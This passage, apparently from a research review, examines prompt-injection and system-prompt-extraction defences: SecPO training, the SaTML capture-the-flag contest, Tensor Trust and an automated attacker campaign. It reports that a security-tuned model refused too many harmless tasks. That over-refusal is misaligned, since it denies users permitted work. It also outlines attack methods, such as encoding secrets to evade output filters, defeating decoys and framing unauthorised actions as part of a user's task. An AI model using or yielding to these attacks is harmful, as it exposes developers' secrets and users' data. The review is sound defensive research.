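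| Meta-SecAlign training | 2.2% | 78.8% |
| SecPO training | 0.0% | 8.8% |

The top row confirms on a 2026 model that sandwiching alone leaves an assistant easy to attack. The middle row shows that, as in 2025, training against static templates stops nearly all static attacks but barely affects the search.

SecPO uses much stronger attacks in training. For each of about 19,000 examples, a program tried up to 240 injected texts against the current version of a small Llama model and kept the most successful. Training then moved the model towards the answer the original model would have given without the injected text. Chen and colleagues later reused the same texts to train Qwen. RPO also searched for attacks during tuning, but on a much smaller scale, and it adjusted only a short text, while SecPO adjusts the model's parameters. These differences may explain much of the gap in how well the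 two methods held up.

Defences often look strong in their designers' own tests, so some caution is appropriate. Attacks on Meta-SecAlign had a reported success rate of 2% before the search raised it to 96%. But Chen and colleagues used an outside attack that had already broken many defences. One of the team, Chawin Sitawarin, had built the search for the 2025 study, so a badly tuned attack is less likely here than it was with RPO. The 8.8% is seven successes in 80 cases, so the true rate for similar cases could be as high as about 16%. The average cost of a successful attack also rose from $5.92 to $34.90.

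Many of the attacks that still worked presented an unauthorised action as a necessary part of the user's task, the same trick that defeated sandwiching.

### Injection rates for commercial models

Chen and colleagues also report results for two leading commercial models on DTaP-Bench, a set of strong static injections. Attacks succeeded 20.8% of the time against GPT-5.5 and 8.1% against Claude Opus 4.6, compared with 50.8% against Qwen3.6-27B without defensive training and 7.6% with SecPO. The models ran in different agent software (OpenClaw for GPT-5.5 and Claude Code for Opus), each with its own instructions and tools, so the ranking may not reflect the models alone.

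They also report that SecPO matched the security of GPT-5.5 against attackers with 800 attempts per task, and say that GPT-5.5 uses several proprietary defences. Security figures for a finished product combine the effects of the system prompt, training and any filters. They can help a developer choose a product but don't show how much safer a different system prompt would make it.

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all reported progress against prompt injections in 2026, and Chen and colleagues worry that these reports have made the problem seem solved. They found that some models designed for security refuse too many harmless tasks. On AgentDyn, where an assistant has to change its plans in response to what it reads, Claude Opus 5 completed 70.0% of 60 ordinary tasks, compared with 83.3% for GPT-5.5 and 71.7% for Qwen3.6-27B, a much smaller model without defensive training. Chen and colleagues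 attribute much of Opus 5's shortfall to excessive refusals.

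## Secrets guarded by a system prompt

Many of the jailbreak results so far depend on an automatic grader, which can mistake a harmless answer for a harmful one. It is easier to check whether a secret has leaked. If a system prompt contains a password and tells the model to protect it, the defence has failed once an attacker can state the password. Researchers have built contests around this test, in which some people write defences and others try to break them.

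### A contest to protect six characters

*Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues, 2024) describes the largest contest with both prompts and filters, held at SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. Each system prompt contained a random string of six letters and digits. A defending team could add up to 512 characters of instructions and two filters on the model's output, one a short Python program and the other a prompted language model. The defended models were GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-70B, both from 2023, so the results are dated.

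The organisers rejected defences that made the model much less useful, because a chatbot can protect any secret by refusing every request. Attackers could first practise on each defence without limit, with random strings in place of the real secret. In the scored phase, they had ten guesses per defence and lost points for every chat they opened.

The contest's 163 registered teams submitted 72 defences, of which 44 passed the usefulness test. Attackers opened 137,063 chats and extracted the secret in 5,461 of them, or 4%. They broke all 44 defences, although 30 of the 65 attacking teams never obtained a secret.

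All three winning defences put decoys, or false secrets, in the system prompt. The decoys slowed down attackers, who had to work out which string was real. But the decoys never changed, so attackers could collect them one by one and tell the model to ignore them.

The winners also filtered the output. Their Python programs removed the secret and its obvious variants, and two of the three also changed the capitalisation of the model's answers. If all six characters are letters, an attacker who knows them but not their capitalisation has 64 possibilities and only ten guesses. Attackers got round this by asking for the secret in a form that preserved its capitalisation. Some filters changed the model's response only when it contained the true secret, so an attacker could confirm a guess without using one of the ten.

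GPT-3.5 followed defensive instructions better than Llama-2 did, but six of the seven best defences ran on Llama-2. One winning team suggested that once GPT-3.5 complied with an attacker, it was also better at following complicated instructions to disguise the secret from a filter.

Attacks succeeded more often in longer conversations. The published percentages imply a success rate of about 3% for chats with one attacker message and about 10% for chats with four or more. This may be because attackers kept talking when a chat was going well, but Debenedetti and colleagues argue that tests with a single message are inadequate.

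### Tensor Trust

*Tensor Trust* (Toyer, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) describes an online game in which each player protects an imaginary bank account. The player chooses an access code and writes instructions that go before and after whatever a visitor types. The model has to reply "access granted" to the correct code, so a player can't win by turning everyone away. An attacker wins by getting the same reply, either by extracting the code and entering it or by getting the model to grant access without it. A program checks the reply for the exact words "access granted".

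The first release of the data contained 126,808 attacks and 46,457 defences. In *What Victims Take Away*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 415,644 attacks on 4,415 other players' accounts from the full record, which runs from June 2023 to February 2024. Only 7.9% of the attacks succeeded, but attackers breached at least 3,316 accounts, or three-quarters. The average account faced 94 attacks, so a low success rate per attack gave little protection.

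Typical defences warned the model not to obey the visitor, put delimiters around the visitor's text, or repeated the instructions. Spotlighting and sandwiching use similar ideas. Toyer and colleagues took these examples from defences that worked when given the correct code on at least two models, so their popularity doesn't show that they delayed attackers.

The evidence is better on defences that players repaired. Players could read every attack against their account, and when they changed a defence after a breach, they usually rewrote the instructions. After a breach, similar attacks succeeded 52% of the time until the player changed the defence, and 22% of the time afterwards. For the exact text that had worked, the rate fell from 86% to 36%, so players often failed to write a prompt that stopped an attack they could read.

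Those averages cover different accounts before and after the change. In a stricter comparison of 203 breaches, the success rate of similar attacks fell by 24.5 percentage points more for the repaired account than for other accounts over the same period (95% interval 13 to 36 points). So rewriting a prompt helped against known attacks.

Players also learned attacks from those used against them. Within a week, they reused 10% of the texts that had broken their own defences, compared with 0.03% of similar texts that were circulating but had not reached them. Of the successful attacks that made the model grant access directly, 23% used a text that the attacker had received before first using it. In this game at least, the difficulty of inventing an attack protected only its first few targets, because other players could then copy it.

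### An attacker that learns over hundreds of rounds

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) replaced the human attackers with a program and ran it for much longer. The system prompt contained three secrets, such as a login token. In each round, a language model wrote ten attacks, and the program scored the responses. The program passed the five best attacks to the next round for revision, along with information about how the defender had responded, and also tried strategies it had rarely used. Gemini 2.5 Pro played both attacker and defender, with its safety filters off.

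A response scored 0.30 for each secret it contained, 0.10 for the chatbot's name, and 0.05 for each copied run of seven or more words from the system prompt. Deep and colleagues tested nine configurations with more than 20,000 attacks. They stopped the long tests after 500 rounds or when a response scored at least 0.9, which would normally mean it contained all three secrets.

| Defence | Rounds until a score of at least 0.9 |
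|---|---|
| None | 9 |
| Filter on the user's input | 39 |
| Rules against revealing secrets | 49 |
| Delimiters around the user's input | 84 |
| System prompt given priority over the user | 247 |
| Security rules before and after the rest of the prompt | 277 |
| All defences except the output filter | not reached in 500 |
| Output filter alone | not reached in 500 |
| All defences together | not reached in 500 |

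Deep and colleagues conclude that every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke. That is true of the four prompt-based defences in the table when used alone, but less clearly true of the configuration with everything except the output filter. In that test, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something, but the highest score was 0.10, too low for even one secret. By the standard Deep and colleagues applied to the other defences, this combination survived. It also included the input filter, so the result doesn't show what the prompt instructions could have done alone.

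### Time to failure

The table shows how long a defence lasts. For a secret, this is often more useful than the share of attacks that succeed, because an attacker needs the password only once. *Gandalf the Red* (Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues, 2025) studies 279,000 attacks from another password game. It defines a similar measure called attacks per exploit, the number of attacks a successful attacker needs, and also measures the share of attackers who never succeed. A developer needs both figures, because an average over successful attackers leaves out everyone who gave up.

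Short tests can make a defence look much stronger than it is. When security rules came before and after the rest of the prompt, only one of the first 250 attacks leaked anything, and it scored 0.05. By round 277, an attack had scored 0.95. For every defence that broke, scores stayed near zero for a long time and then jumped to 0.9 or more in a single round. A developer watching the highest score would have had little warning.

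The order of the defences in the table is less certain than it looks, because Deep and colleagues report only one long campaign for each defence that broke. If two defences had the same constant chance of failing in every round, one would still last at least seven times as long as the other about a quarter of the time, and 277 rounds is about seven times 39. This is only a rough check, because an attacker that learns doesn't have a constant chance of success. Showing that one prompt lasts longer than another would take repeated campaigns.

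Deep and colleagues also tested three commercial models with their standard safety settings on and no added defence.

| Model | Attacks that leaked something | Highest score | Rounds to reach that score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23% | 0.90 | 300 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20% | 1.00 | 10 |
| GPT-5.4 | 49% | 1.00 | 10 |

All three models revealed all three secrets. Claude Sonnet 4.6 took 300 rounds to reveal them all in one response, but its score rose in steps, so it had leaked some information earlier.

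Each model attacked itself, so Claude Sonnet 4.6 may have been better at defending or worse at attacking. Testing all three against the same attacker would separate these explanations. Deep and colleagues also didn't try the defensive prompts on GPT-5.4 or Claude, so the results don't show how much a system prompt would have delayed the attacker on either model.

### What the zero means

The output filter is ordinary software that blocks a response if it contains text from the system prompt. Deep and colleagues ran three campaigns of 500 rounds against the filter alone and three against all the defences together. They report no leaks in 15,000 attacks. (Six campaigns of 5,000 attacks would make 30,000, so the published total may refer to each configuration separately.)

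If the 15,000 attacks had been independent draws from one source, the 95% upper bound on the leak rate would be

$$1-0.05^{1/15000}\approx 0.02\%.$$

But the attacks within a campaign were not independent, since the program based many of them on earlier results. One could instead treat each campaign as a single trial. With no failures in six trials, the upper bound is

$$1-0.05^{1/6}\approx 39\%,$$

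and that is the bound on the share of similar campaigns that would succeed. It applies only to this attacking program, and it pools two different defences. Another attacker could do better.

A more serious problem is that the filter and the scoring program checked for almost the same thing. The scoring program counted a leak only if the response contained a secret, the chatbot's name, or a run of words from the system prompt, and the filter blocked responses that contained text from the system prompt. If the filter worked as described, the score had to be zero, however good the attacks were. The experiment therefore shows that the filter's code worked, but not that the attacker couldn't learn the secrets.

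Deep and colleagues acknowledge that both programs miss paraphrased and encoded leaks. This also affected the search, because an attack that produced a disguised secret would have scored zero, and the search would have had no basis for developing it further. The SaTML contest avoided this problem by requiring attackers to submit the correct secret, regardless of how the model had revealed it. Under that rule, every defence failed, including those with filters.

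An earlier experiment shows that a 0% extraction rate like this one may hold only against the attack tested. *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models* (2023) evaluated a defense that blocked any response sharing five consecutive words with the system prompt. With this defense, extraction by the original attack fell to 0% on all three models, including GPT-4. The researchers then revised the attack so that the model altered its output in a way they could reverse. The revised attack recovered 68% to 80% of the prompts from Llama-2-70B, depending on the collection of prompts. It recovered almost none from Alpaca-7B, a much smaller model, because that model couldn't follow the instructions for altering the text. These models are old, but a more capable model would presumably be better at disguising its output.

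More recent work supports this. *Evaluation and Hardening of LLM System Instructions Against Extraction via Encoding Attacks* (2026) explains that a model may refuse a direct request for its instructions but reveal them when asked for them in a different output format. Rahman and Kim (2026), in *The Framing Gap*, found that a filter on outgoing text failed against an encoding it had not been written for, while a rule limiting where the assistant could send data stopped every attack.

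An output filter is still worth having because it takes few resources, no prompt can change its rule, and it stops the plain leaks that got past the prompt-based defences. But a developer can do better by keeping passwords out of the system prompt, as Deep and colleagues also recommend. Ordinary software can use the password when the model requests an action, so the model has no password to reveal.

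### How far this applies to toxicity

The defenders at SaTML knew exactly which six characters they had to protect, and attackers still got past their filters. Debenedetti and colleagues expect filtering to be harder for less clearly defined concepts, such as misinformation. Toxicity is also such a concept. Nobody can list every possible insult for a program to search for, so the developer has to use a classifier, which has the blind spots described earlier. A filter that works for exact strings may therefore not work for toxicity.

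She could also produce the same misleading zero by blocking every response that Detoxify scores above 0.05 and then using Detoxify to measure the toxicity of the responses that get through. None will score above 0.05, even if an attacker has found a kind of abuse that Detoxify doesn't recognise. To find out whether the filter works, she needs a different judge, ideally a human one.

Toxicity is in one respect easier to filter than secrets. An attacker can decode an encoded password and use it, but an insult that only he can read hardly abuses anyone. Disguised output is therefore less of a problem if the developer is concerned about abusive language that ordinary users might see than if the forbidden output is a set of dangerous instructions.

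The failure of the prompt-based defences is more relevant to choosing a system prompt, but it isn't direct evidence about low-toxicity prompts either. Developers train models to avoid abusive language, but not to protect a particular random string, so attackers may find it harder to elicit abuse than a password. One of the winning SaTML teams tried to use this training by telling the model that sharing the secret would be toxic, unethical and illegal, but attackers broke that defence too.

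Every system prompt in the SaTML contest began with a standard paragraph that told the model to be helpful and honest and to avoid toxic content. That paragraph could do little to protect the secret, because repeating six characters is not toxic. A developer who selects a prompt for low toxicity should expect equally little protection for any passwords in it.

Limited evidence suggests that attacks on secrets can also work on rules about content. Toyer and colleagues adapted three attacks from their game to make ChatGPT, Claude and Bard tell a joke about a political leader, which the chatbots all refused to do when asked directly. One attack worked reliably on all three chatbots, while the other two did no better than irrelevant text. The chatbots date from 2023 and a political joke isn't necessarily abusive, so this shows only that some attacks carry over from one kind of rule to the other.
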